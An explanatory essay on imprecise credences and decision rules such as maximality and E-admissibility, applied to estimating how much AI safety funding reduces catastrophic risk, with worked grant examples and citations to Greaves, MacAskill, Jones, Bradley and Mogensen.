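# Imprecise credences as an alternative to point estimates of AI risk reduction

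## Single-number estimates of AI risk reduction and what a set of probabilities is

A credence is a degree of belief on the probability scale. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 is 30% confident that it will rain. Orthodox decision theory assigns a rational person one exact number, called a precise credence, for every claim. A rival tradition in philosophy and statistics holds that evidence is often too thin or too mixed to single out one number, and that a set of probability functions, called an imprecise credence, then better describes a reasonable state of belief.

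The disagreement matters in practice for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. People who recommend funding this work usually offer a point estimate, a single number for how much a given sum would lower the risk, and compare it with what the same money could do elsewhere. If the evidence supports only a set of numbers, and some of them are negative, meaning that the funding would raise the risk, the comparison may not favor either use of the money.

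### Two point estimates

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argue that far-future effects matter more than anything else about our most important present choices. Their argument depends on an example of spending whose expected benefit to the far future far exceeds the best that money can do in the near future. Their near-future benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their far-future candidates include asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness, but AI safety has by far the largest estimated benefit.

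Two inputs give the fall in risk. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, one at least as bad as human extinction, at no less than 0.1%. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.01 gives 0.00001, so $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001%. A donation of $100 is one ten-millionth of $1 billion. If the benefit scales in proportion, $100 lowers the probability by 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. (They defend the proportional step by arguing that returns to spending more likely diminish than increase, so that small sums should do no worse than their share.)

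The final step is to multiply by the number of lives at stake, for which they give three estimates. The last column below compares each result with the 0.025 lives that bednets save.

| Expected future lives | What the estimate rests on | Lives per $100 | Multiple of bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | A floor for any reasonable estimate, given some chance of space settlement or digital minds | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |
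| 10¹⁸ (low) | For instance, a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity fills the Solar System, and none in anything larger | 1 million | 40 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | Humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with ten billion lives per century | 100 | 4,000 |

The 0.1% is much better supported than the 1%. It is backed by surveys, including one of 352 AI researchers with a median answer of 5%, and Greaves and MacAskill chose a figure far below that to be conservative. They write that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work, so the 1% is their own judgment. It also reflects the field as they saw it in 2021, when the one major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it. They call this neglect crucial to the argument, so the figure does not automatically apply to a later, better-funded field.

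An error in the size of the 1% would hardly affect the conclusion. Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety beats bednets as long as $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 2.5 in a billion, which is 4,000 times less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. But an error in the sign would reverse it. The sign of an intervention is whether it does more good than harm in expectation, compared with not carrying it out. If $100 of spending *raised* the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion, the same multiplication would give an expected loss of 100 lives, or a million, or a trillion.

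Large numbers do not depend on counting future people. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model in which a representative person cares only about her own life. She divides her income between consumption and reducing AI risk over one period, ten years in the baseline, and at its end faces a single risk of extinction. If she spends *x*, the risk is

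δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α is the speed at which money removes it. Since nobody has an intuition about α, Jones sets it through a more tangible quantity, ξ: the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline has δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Remaining life is worth $10 million, a standard figure in US regulation and about 180 times annual consumption per person.

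On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In the model, spending nothing is best when ξ × T × W is below 1, where T is the length of the period in years and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. The baseline value is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above the threshold.

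The true values of φ and ξ are unknown, so Jones runs the model 10 million times, drawing δ₀ uniformly from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99, with similar ranges for the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of them and exactly zero in 33.1%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and reports Jones as saying that he cannot name the exact right figure, only that it is far above present spending. Gilson attributes the zero-spending runs to negligible risk or ineffective efforts. The model excludes a third possibility, that spending increases the risk. In its formula, risk can only fall or stay level as *x* rises, and neither φ nor ξ is ever negative.

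The ten million simulations show how strongly the answer depends on the inputs, but they do not avoid the need for a point estimate. Each run treats its own draw as known, so 8.1% is an average of the budgets that would be best if one knew the truth. A government that must set one budget without knowing the truth would average the benefit instead. Spending one year's GDP removes φ × δ₀ × ξ of risk. If the draws are independent, the average of that product is 0.5 × 1% × 0.495, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The possible reductions run from zero to almost two points, but the expected reduction is a single number, and it would still be a single number if the ranges were wider or ξ could be negative. Averaging over one probability distribution gives each option one expected value, so for any two options, either one has the higher expected value or they tie.

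### Credal sets

The expected value of an option is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. Computing it requires a probability function, which assigns each relevant possibility a number from 0 to 1, following the laws of probability. Greaves and MacAskill use one in their main calculation, and a planner who averaged over Jones's parameter ranges would also use one.

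A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent what a person believes. Many authors, including Greaves and MacAskill, call it a representor. The person's credence in a claim is imprecise if members of the set give the claim different probabilities, for example every value from 0.4 to 0.7. The members must carry no weights, because otherwise one could take their weighted average and return to a single function. An option has one expected value under each member, and its expected value interval runs from the lowest of these to the highest. Greaves and MacAskill describe a more general version in which the value of outcomes can also vary across the set, but the points at issue here arise even when only the probabilities vary.

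A hypothetical programme will either work, lowering the probability of catastrophe by two units, or backfire, raising it by two units. A unit is the 0.001% from the estimate above. The alternative is to do nothing, which leaves the probability unchanged. The example ignores the programme's cost. If *p* is the probability that the programme works, the expected reduction is 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2 units.

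A funder with a precise credence of 0.6 gets an expected reduction of 0.4 units and should fund the programme. If her credence is instead imprecise, ranging from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected reduction ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. The programme is then better than nothing on some probabilities in her set and worse on others. Under maximality, she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set, so she prefers neither funding the programme nor doing nothing.

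The two options are not equally good either. If they were, adding a small bonus to one would make it better than the other. Suppose that doing nothing came with a guaranteed reduction of 0.1 units from some unrelated source, which she would lose by funding the programme. The programme's interval still contains 0.1, so neither option is better even with the bonus. The two options are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

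The interval only summarises the set, and it can mislead, because whether two options are comparable depends on their expected values under each member of the set. A second programme might work or backfire exactly when the first does but always bring 0.1 units more reduction. Its interval, −0.3 to 0.9, would overlap almost entirely with that of the first, but its expected value would be higher under every member of the set, so the funder should clearly prefer it.

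### Imprecision and ordinary uncertainty

Several more familiar conditions resemble an imprecise credence, and none of them would leave this funder without a ranking.

A precise distribution can be as wide as one likes. Suppose the programme's effect could be anything from a 10-unit rise in risk to a 10.8-unit fall, with every value equally likely. Someone who believes this is much less certain of the outcome than the funder who considered only two units either way. The expected reduction is still 0.4, and funding is still the better option.

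How easily a credence would move also makes no difference to a choice that has to be made now. Suppose the funder has a precise credence of 0.6 and thinks a study next year has a 60% chance of raising it to 0.8 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.3. The probability-weighted average of those two values is 0.6, as it must be if her credences are coherent. This instability gives her a good reason to pay for the study, and perhaps to wait for it if waiting would do little harm. But if she has to choose between the programme and nothing today, the expected reduction is 0.4 and she should fund the programme.

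Confidence intervals cause the most confusion because they are also given as a pair of numbers. A 95% confidence interval comes from a statistical procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Suppose data on past programmes gave an interval from −1 to 1.8 units. Like the funder's expected value interval, it spans zero, but its ends are candidate values for the effect itself, whereas the ends of the funder's interval are expected values under different probability functions. Someone who combines the data with a precise prior credence gets one expected effect, perhaps 0.4 units, and has reason to act on it whether or not the result is statistically significant.

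Finally, experts can disagree even when each of them has a precise credence. Suppose one expert's credence that the programme works is 0.4 and another's is 0.7. The first expects harm and the second expects benefit, and neither doubts which option is better. A funder who gives the two equal weight arrives at a credence of 0.55 and an expected reduction of 0.2. Her own credence becomes imprecise only if she concludes that no particular weighting is justified and keeps the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7. The spread of expert opinion does not settle whether she should conclude that.

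### The level of risk and the change in it

Much of the public argument about AI risk is about how probable a catastrophe is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%. A funder needs to know how much her money would change that probability. Greaves and MacAskill calculate the change by multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the fraction of it that the spending removes. Imprecision in the first factor has very different results from imprecision in the second.

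Suppose first that only the level of risk is imprecise, ranging from 0.1% to 10%, and everyone accepts that $1 billion removes 1% of that risk. The reduction then ranges from 0.001% to 0.1%. On the restricted estimate of future lives, $100 spent on AI safety saves between 100 and 10,000 lives in expectation. AI safety beats bednets on every member of the credal set, even though the set spans a factor of 100.

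Suppose instead that the level of risk is exactly 5% and the fraction of it that the spending removes is imprecise, from −0.1% to 1%. The negative values represent spending that slightly increases the risk, for instance because safety research also helps developers build more dangerous systems sooner. On the same restricted estimate, the result for $100 ranges from an expected loss of 500 lives to an expected gain of 5,000. The set now contains probability functions on which the money would do more good if spent on bednets or not spent at all, and complete agreement on how dangerous AI is would not remove them.

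The level of risk still affects how much to spend. In Jones's model, lowering δ₀ from 1% to 0.1%, with the other baseline values unchanged, reduces the best budget from 15.8% of GDP to zero, because even effective spending then removes too little risk to be worth its cost. A society with an imprecise credence about the level could therefore find some budgets incomparable, even without considering that spending might backfire. But the level only scales the benefit and cannot turn a reduction in risk into an increase. If the stakes are as large as Greaves and MacAskill think, making a positive effect a hundred or a thousand times smaller doesn't change the ranking.

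Besides changing the probability of an AI catastrophe, a programme could alter how well the future goes if no catastrophe occurs, or affect the chance of some other disaster, such as a war. Someone can therefore be confident that a programme makes an AI catastrophe less likely and still have an imprecise credence about whether it makes the world better overall.

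## How to choose when beliefs are a set: maximality and the rival rules

When a funder's credences are imprecise, the expected value of each option is an interval, and these intervals often overlap. Bradley points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, a 2015 paper on decision rules for such beliefs, that one then can't simply choose the option with the highest expected value.

Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several replacements for maximizing expected value, all of which reduce to it when the set has only one member. When the members rank options differently, the rules can favor different options, so two funders with the same beliefs and aims may make different grants if they follow different rules.

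### Four options and one unknown probability

Suppose that publishing technical safety work might speed up a dangerous race between AI developers, because the same results help them build more capable systems. Let *p* be the chance that it does. The funder's credal set contains every value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.6. Other groups already publish work of this kind, so *p* is the same whatever she decides. She has four options, which she values in arbitrary units:

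- Grant A pays for more published safety work. It is worth 10 if publication does not speed up the race and −10 if it does, so its expected value is 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p.
- Grant B pays for emergency planning for a faster race. It is worth 12 if the race speeds up and −8 if it doesn't, because the planning takes skilled people away from other work. Its expected value is 12p − 8(1 − p), or 20p − 8.
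- The Sure grant pays for a small project worth 0.5 whatever happens to the race.
- No grant is worth 0.

| Option | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.45 | Value at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Grant B | −4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sure grant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No grant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A precise credence would make the choice easy. At 0.4, Grant A is the best option, with a value of 2. Grant B is best at 0.5, where it is worth 2 and Grant A is worth 0. But the funder's evidence does not favor 0.4 over 0.5.

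### Maximality

The idea behind maximality is older than its use with probabilities. Sen (1997) notes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, whereas economists usually assume a chooser who has ranked all her options. Sen's 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice* distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if the chooser judges no alternative to be better. If her ranking has gaps, there may be no optimal option, but a finite list always contains a maximal one as long as her preferences don't run in a circle.

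*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the rule to Sen's work of 1970. Sen's concept applies to any incomplete ranking, whatever the reason for the gaps. The statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, gave the rule for sets of probabilities the name maximality. Write Eₚ(X) for the expected value of option X at a given *p*. The rule is then:

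Prefer X to Y if and only if Eₚ(X) > Eₚ(Y) for every *p* in the set.

Under maximality, the funder may choose any option unless she prefers another to it. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018), a survey first published in 2007, explains the rule through Walley's idea of a buying price. To compare options X and Y, the funder calculates the expected value of X − Y under each member of the set and finds the lowest. If it is above zero, she would pay something to swap Y for X however the remaining uncertainty about *p* turned out, which is a good reason to say she prefers X.

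In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) adds a matching definition of indifference, under which an agent is indifferent between two options only if their expected values are equal on every credence function in her set. If she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent, the two are incomparable for her.

The four options give six pairs to compare. Grant A is better than Grant B when *p* is below 0.45 and worse when it is above. Grant A is better than the Sure grant only when *p* is below 0.475, and better than No grant only when it is below 0.5. Grant B is better than the Sure grant only when *p* is above 0.425, and better than No grant only when it is above 0.4. All five thresholds lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so the funder has no preference in these five pairs. In the remaining pair, the Sure grant is worth 0.5 more than No grant at every *p*. Maximality therefore rules out No grant and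 permits the other three, none of which is optimal in Sen's sense.

### E-admissibility

E-admissibility is a stricter test. It permits an option only if the option comes first on at least one member of the set:

Permit X if and only if, for some *p* in the set, Eₚ(X) ≥ Eₚ(Y) for every available Y.

The rule comes from the philosopher Levi's 1974 paper *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, though Troffaes finds a trace of it in a 1952 article by the statistician I. J. Good. The rule stays close to orthodox decision theory. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi observes that people who insist on precise credences and people who reject them can both require a permissible option to maximize expected utility on some probability distribution. They disagree about whether a rational person must settle on one distribution.

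Bradley compares the credal set to a committee. Under E-admissibility, the funder may choose any option that is at least one member's favorite. Under maximality, she discards an option only if every member prefers the same rival to it.

In the grant example, A is the favorite for *p* up to 0.45 and B is the favorite from 0.45 upward. The better of the two is worth at least 1 at every *p*, so the Sure grant, which is worth 0.5, is never a favorite. E-admissibility rules out the Sure grant and No grant, leaving A and B.

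*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives a simpler case with the same structure. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 regardless. The event's probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. At every probability in that range, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so E-admissibility rules out the guaranteed 0.4, while maximality permits all three options.

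A defender of E-admissibility can say that the funder knows choosing the Sure grant is a mistake, because on every probability she takes seriously, some other grant is worth at least twice as much. Mogensen accepts this as a fault in maximality, which can permit an option that no precise version of the funder's beliefs would permit.

The reply is that she does not know which grant to choose instead. If she switches to B and *p* is 0.2, she gets −4. If she switches to A and *p* is 0.6, she gets −2. Neither A nor B is better than the Sure grant at every value of *p* in her set, so she can fairly say that she has no overall reason to prefer either one to it.

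E-admissibility can also forbid an option that it would permit against each rival separately. It would permit the Sure grant if the only alternative were A, which is worse when *p* is above 0.475, or if the only alternative were B, which is worse when *p* is below 0.425. But it forbids the Sure grant when all three are available. Bradley counts this against the rule, arguing that an option acceptable next to each rival separately should be acceptable next to both. Mogensen makes the related point that no fixed set of preferences between pairs of options can generate the rule's verdicts.

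The objection will persuade only someone who already thinks that choices should be based on pairwise comparisons. Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, see an advantage in doing without that assumption. They construct two credal sets that differ in a single boundary point. Maximality gives the same verdicts for both, but E-admissibility gives different ones, because one option is optimal at exactly that point. The result matters for the theory, but a funder who can barely say whether *p* reaches 0.6 will never need such fine distinctions.

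Troffaes shows that maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are two options. For the kind of set in this example, they also agree if the chooser may randomize (a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 1 at every *p*, more than the Sure grant). So for such sets, the two rules can differ only when there are three or more options and the chooser can't randomize.

### Interval dominance, and why the ends of the intervals are not enough

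The expected value intervals in the example run from −2 to 6 for Grant A and from −4 to 4 for Grant B. Interval dominance uses nothing else:

Prefer X to Y if and only if the lowest expected value of X is higher than the highest expected value of Y.

Bradley traces the idea to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who discussed it in 1983 and changed his mind after criticism from Seidenfeld. For the four grants, it gives the same answer as maximality. The Sure grant's interval lies wholly above No grant's, and every other pair of intervals overlaps.

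Troffaes gives an example in which interval dominance and maximality differ. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value is between 1.12 and 2.8. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, so its expected value is between about 0.93 and 2.78. Interval dominance permits both options because these intervals overlap. Maximality rules out the second because the first has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, by 0.02 at 70% and by almost 0.19 at 28%.

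Interval dominance misses this because it evaluates the two options under different probabilities. It compares 1.12, which assumes a 28% chance of heads, with 2.78, which assumes 70%. But both options depend on the same coin, so its chance of heads must be the same for both. Maximality compares the options at the same probability each time.

Comparing only the ends of the intervals can also produce a preference that the full set of beliefs doesn't support. Each end of Grant A's interval is 2 higher than the corresponding end of Grant B's, so a rule that preferred the option whose lowest and highest values are both higher would choose A. Yet B is better whenever *p* is above 0.45, and at 0.6 it is better by 6. The intervals hide this because A does well at the values of *p* where B does badly.

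Bradley compares two bets on a coin of completely unknown bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. Both expected values range from £0 to £1, so a rule that uses only the intervals has to treat the bets as equal. But the single-toss bet is better for every bias except the two extremes, where the bets are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives another example of information that intervals leave out. Heads and tails may each have a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, but on every function in the set the two probabilities add up to 1.

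(Bradley actually uses a slightly stronger version of maximality, on which an option also loses to a rival that is never worse on any member and better on at least one. It rules out the ten-toss bet, which the strict version permits because the bets tie at the extremes. The two versions agree about the four grants.)

Troffaes recommends interval dominance as a quick first screen because it keeps every option that maximality permits and takes fewer calculations. For *n* options, interval dominance requires 2*n* calculations of a lowest or highest value, whereas maximality requires *n*² − *n*. With 100 options, interval dominance takes 200 calculations and maximality takes 9,900.

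### Rules that give each option a score

The remaining rules give each option a single score and choose the option with the best score, so they nearly always pick just one. To calculate the scores, they need something besides the funder's beliefs and values.

The worst-case rule, often called Gamma-maximin, scores an option by its lowest expected value:

Choose the X for which the minimum of Eₚ(X) over the set is highest.

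Its best-known source is a 1989 article by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Troffaes describes the rule as the best strategy in a game against an opponent who picks the probability after seeing the choice. Grant A scores −2, Grant B −4, the Sure grant 0.5 and No grant 0, so the Sure grant is the best option under this rule.

Mogensen thinks the rule goes too far in *requiring* people to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct, even if such pessimism is permissible. The two grants' worst estimates also assume different values of *p*, 0.6 for Grant A and 0.2 for Grant B.

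Because of this, facts that are the same for every option can change the choice. Suppose the funder made another grant just like B last year and cannot cancel it. That grant adds 20p − 8 to her total whichever option she takes now. Grant A brings the total to 2 at every *p*, while the Sure grant brings it to between −3.5 and 4.5, so the worst-case rule now chooses Grant A. Maximality gives the same result as before, because the old grant adds the same amount to both sides of every comparison. Bradley demonstrates a similar reversal with a die and a coin and counts it as a flaw. A supporter of the worst-case rule could answer that the funder is hedging, and that a person who wants a guaranteed result should care about what she already holds.

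The Hurwicz rule mixes the worst and best cases. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for choices under complete ignorance, and Bradley sets out the version for credal sets:

Choose the X for which α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value) is highest.

The weight α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the chooser's pessimism. At α = 1 the rule becomes the worst-case rule, and at α = 0 it becomes its optimistic opposite, Gamma-maximax, which chooses Grant A for its best case of 6. With equal weights the scores are 2 for Grant A, 0 for Grant B, 0.5 for the Sure grant and 0 for No grant, so the rule again chooses Grant A. Above α = 0.6875 it chooses the Sure grant instead. The funder could not determine from any evidence about AI whether her α should be 0.6 or 0.7. The rule also does not choose Grant B at any α, although B is the best option over three eighths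 of the range.

Minimax regret scores an option by how much the funder could lose by not having chosen something else. At each *p*, the regret of an option is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option available:

Choose the X for which the maximum, over the set, of [best available Eₚ − Eₚ(X)] is lowest.

This rule also comes from the older theory of choice under complete ignorance, and Bradley offers his version for credal sets as a new rule that deserves more study. Grant A's largest regret is 6, at *p* = 0.6, where it yields −2 and Grant B yields 4. The other options have their largest regrets at *p* = 0.2, where Grant A does best: 10 for Grant B, 5.5 for the Sure grant and 6 for No grant. The rule selects the Sure grant because its largest regret is the smallest, though by only half a unit.

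The margin depends on which other grants are available. Without Grant B, the best alternative at *p* = 0.6 would be the Sure grant, and Grant A's largest regret would drop from 6 to 2.5. Under this rule, the funder therefore chooses Grant A when B is unavailable and the Sure grant when B is available, although she does not want B in either case. Bradley compares this kind of behavior to a diner who orders chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak.

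Levi's full theory, which uses the worst-case rule to break ties among E-admissible options, has a similar problem. With all four options available, Grants A and B are E-admissible and A has the better worst case, so the funder chooses A. Without Grant B, the Sure grant becomes E-admissible and has a better worst case than A, so she chooses the Sure grant. The presence of Grant B again changes her choice between two other options, but in the opposite direction.

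### Taking away the Sure grant

The table below compares the verdicts on all four options with the verdicts after the Sure grant is gone.

| Rule | With all four options | Without the Sure grant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B or Sure | A, B or No grant |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A or B |
| Interval dominance | A, B or Sure | A, B or No grant |
| Worst-case rule | Sure | No grant |
| Hurwicz rule, equal weights | A | A |
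| Minimax regret | Sure | A or No grant (tied at 6) |

Every rule except interval dominance chooses from among the options that maximality permits, and this is not specific to the example. If one option is better than another on every member of a closed set like this one, it also has the better worst case, the better best case and the smaller maximum regret, and the other option is not the best on any member. Someone who favors a more decisive rule can therefore usually reject every option that maximality forbids and argue that others should be forbidden too.

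When the Sure grant disappears, maximality permits No grant, even though neither the funder's beliefs nor the value of doing nothing has changed. The No grant option was impermissible before only because she preferred the Sure grant to it. She never preferred A or B to it, because A could be worth as little as −2 and B as little as −4.

Under maximality, an option can't rule out an alternative if any member of the set makes it worse than that alternative, however large its possible benefit. A Sure grant worth only 0.001 would still have ruled out No grant, but Grant A can't, even though it might be worth 6.

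The same change looks stranger in reverse, when the Sure grant is added to A, B and No grant, all of which were permissible. It eliminates one of the three and leaves the other two. If the three had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than all of them. Mogensen notes that maximality violates a standard consistency condition here, which requires that options permissible in the smaller set either all remain permissible or all be eliminated when another option is added. Bradley thinks the condition is reasonable only when a single scale measures all the options. The funder has a different scale for every *p*, and permissible options may each be good in a different way.

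### Why a larger set gives fewer preferences

Under maximality, an agent prefers one option to another when it has higher expected value under every member of the set. Adding a member therefore adds a condition, which can remove an existing preference but can't create a new one. Raising the upper end of the range in the grant example while keeping the lower end at 0.2 illustrates this.

| Range of p | Preferences that hold on every member | Permitted by maximality |
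|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.35 | A over Sure, Sure over No grant, No grant over B, and the three that follow from these | A |
| 0.2 to 0.46 | A over Sure, A over No grant, Sure over No grant | A, B |
| 0.2 to 0.48 | A over No grant, Sure over No grant | A, B, Sure |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Sure over No grant | A, B, Sure |

With the narrowest range, the funder can still rank all the options, although her credence is imprecise. As the range widens, she gradually loses parts of this ranking. Even with a range from 0 to 1, she would still prefer the Sure grant to No grant, because its advantage does not depend on *p*.

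For a fixed list of options, then, widening the set can add to the options maximality permits but never remove any. Troffaes finds the same property in E-admissibility and interval dominance but not in the worst-case rule. When the set's upper end is 0.46, the worst-case rule chooses Grant A, whose lowest value is 0.8. Raising the upper end to 0.48 lowers that value to 0.4, and the rule chooses the Sure grant instead. The wider set thus reverses the preference under the worst-case rule, whereas under maximality it only removes the preference. The worst-case rule also still selects an option under complete ignorance.

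This result is about adding functions to the set or removing them, not about learning. New evidence changes the probabilities that each function assigns, and it can widen the range for a particular claim.

Under maximality, a single member of the set is enough to remove a preference, even if the options differ only slightly there. If the upper end of the range is 0.48, Grant A is worse than the Sure grant only above 0.475, and by at most 0.1, while at the lower end it is better by 5.5. The funder still has no preference between them. She can't discount the values above 0.475 as improbable, because the members of the set have no weights, so she can only argue that those values don't belong in the set.

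### The case for maximality and the complaint against it

The usual defense of maximality is that it adds nothing to what the evidence supports. Mogensen quotes the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who write that it "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none." He points out that any other rule that works through preferences between pairs and always respects unanimity across the set must sometimes have the funder prefer X to Y even though some member of her set does not favor X. She then needs a reason to override that member. Her evidence supplies none, because if it did, she would have left the member out.

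Under the Hurwicz rule, the funder's choice between Grant A and the Sure grant depends entirely on an added parameter, α, which measures her temperament and has nothing to do with AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that leaving some options incomparable is no objection to imprecise credences, because people adopt a credal set partly to represent options that they cannot compare.

The usual complaint about maximality is that it permits too much, and Bradley, who defends the rule, gives a good example. His example compares the earlier bet, which pays £1 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, with the ten-toss bet plus a guaranteed penny. If the coin can never land heads, the penny makes the ten-toss bet better, so maximality permits it, though hardly anyone would call it a sensible choice. E-admissibility also permits it, because it is the best option at that extreme bias. The worst-case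 rule requires it, because its worst outcome is a penny rather than nothing. Of the rules above, only minimax regret reliably gives the intuitive answer, but it has the diner's problem.

Bradley concludes that every more decisive rule he examines has some flaw, and that maximality is best understood as a necessary condition on rational choice. He accepts it only as a way of eliminating options, not as an endorsement of every option that remains, just as a vegetarian can cross the meat off a menu without claiming that the remaining dishes are equally good. Mogensen is similarly cautious. He thinks we cannot rule maximality out, because he knows of no rule that is better all things considered.

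That defense relies on comparing faults, and people weigh them differently. Someone who doesn't mind that E-admissibility depends on the whole list of options has little reason to let the funder choose the Sure grant. The menu reading also limits what follows from calling an option permissible. If the Sure grant is unavailable, maximality doesn't rule out making no grant, but that is weaker than saying that making no grant is as good a choice as A or B.

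## The case for sets of probabilities, and Mogensen's result about charity rankings

A funder needs a rule like maximality only if her beliefs form a set of probabilities. The main argument that beliefs should often take this form starts from the state of the evidence.

### Evidence that does not single out a number

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has to estimate the probability that the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. She might say 0.75, but nothing she knows about the climate favors 0.75 over 0.7497. A defender of precise credences can dismiss a difference this small as rounding, but that reply is less convincing when the evidence is so thin that 0.4 and 0.7 are equally defensible.

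The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favors one answer over another, from its weight, which is how much evidence there is. A single probability leaves out the weight. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while a second coin has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. The balance is even for both coins, so a person with precise credences will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 for each, even though only the first 0.5 has any weight of evidence behind it. A person with credal sets would assign heads only the value 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

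In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010), Elga quotes Joyce's view that the proper response to incomplete or ambiguous evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all." Elga argues that credences must be precise, but he gives an example that supports Joyce's side. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see what number could express the right degree of confidence that the next object will be toothpaste, and being cleverer would not help an observer find one.

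Evidence can also fail to single out a number because it conflicts. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined the untested coin, and one reports that it favors heads while the other reports that it favors tails. There is now more evidence than before, but it still points to no particular probability. (For this reason, the width of a credal set is not simply a measure of how little evidence someone has.)

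The traditional way to get a probability without evidence is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how one lists them. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of a book taken from a shelf where every cover has a single color. The probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten named colors. The same problem arises in science. Climate models include the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls, which describe nearly the same thing, since one is the inverse of the other. Treating all times as equally likely makes some fall rates more likely than others.

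Defenders of precise credences reply that such credences can also represent the weight of evidence. Seeing the coin land heads could shift the credence of someone who has watched no tosses, but would barely shift that of someone who has watched a hundred, so their beliefs differ even though both assign 0.5. On their view, though, this difference doesn't affect what either person should bet today, and many people would rather bet on the tested coin.

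Daniel Ellsberg described a sharper version of this preference in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. They would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For someone maximizing expected value, the first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than black, and the second only if black is more probable than red, so no single probability function allows both. With a credal set, the probability of black runs from 0 to two thirds, and people can be seen as preferring bets whose chances they know. That doesn't prove the preference is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports another explanation, that people suspect anyone offering them a bet has an advantage.

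Joyce's argument is strongest as a claim that evidence can fail to justify a single precise credence. It does not determine where the boundaries of the set should lie, and a set that ends at exactly 0.7 may look as arbitrary as a credence of exactly 0.55. Mogensen suggests that probability functions might belong to the set to a greater or lesser degree, which would avoid a sharp boundary.

### Small improvements that settle nothing

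Another argument for imprecision starts from choices. Suppose the stranger with the bag offers a woman either £4 for certain or £10 if the next object is toothpaste, and she cannot decide. He then raises the certain sum to £4.10, and she still cannot decide. Like the funder offered a small bonus for doing nothing, she cannot have judged the original options exactly equal. Philosophers call this pattern insensitivity to sweetening.

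If she has a precise credence *p*, the bet is worth £10 × *p* to her. She is indifferent between the bet and exactly that sum for certain, but a penny more or less would give her a preference. If her credences instead run from 0.2 to 0.7, the bet is worth between £2 and £7, and under maximality she has no preference between it and any certain sum inside that range.

The pattern is also a reply to an old behaviorist objection that indifference and incomparability are the same, because a person has to pick one option either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a small bonus can distinguish them. Adding it to one option makes an indifferent person prefer that option, but may not do so for someone who finds the two incomparable.

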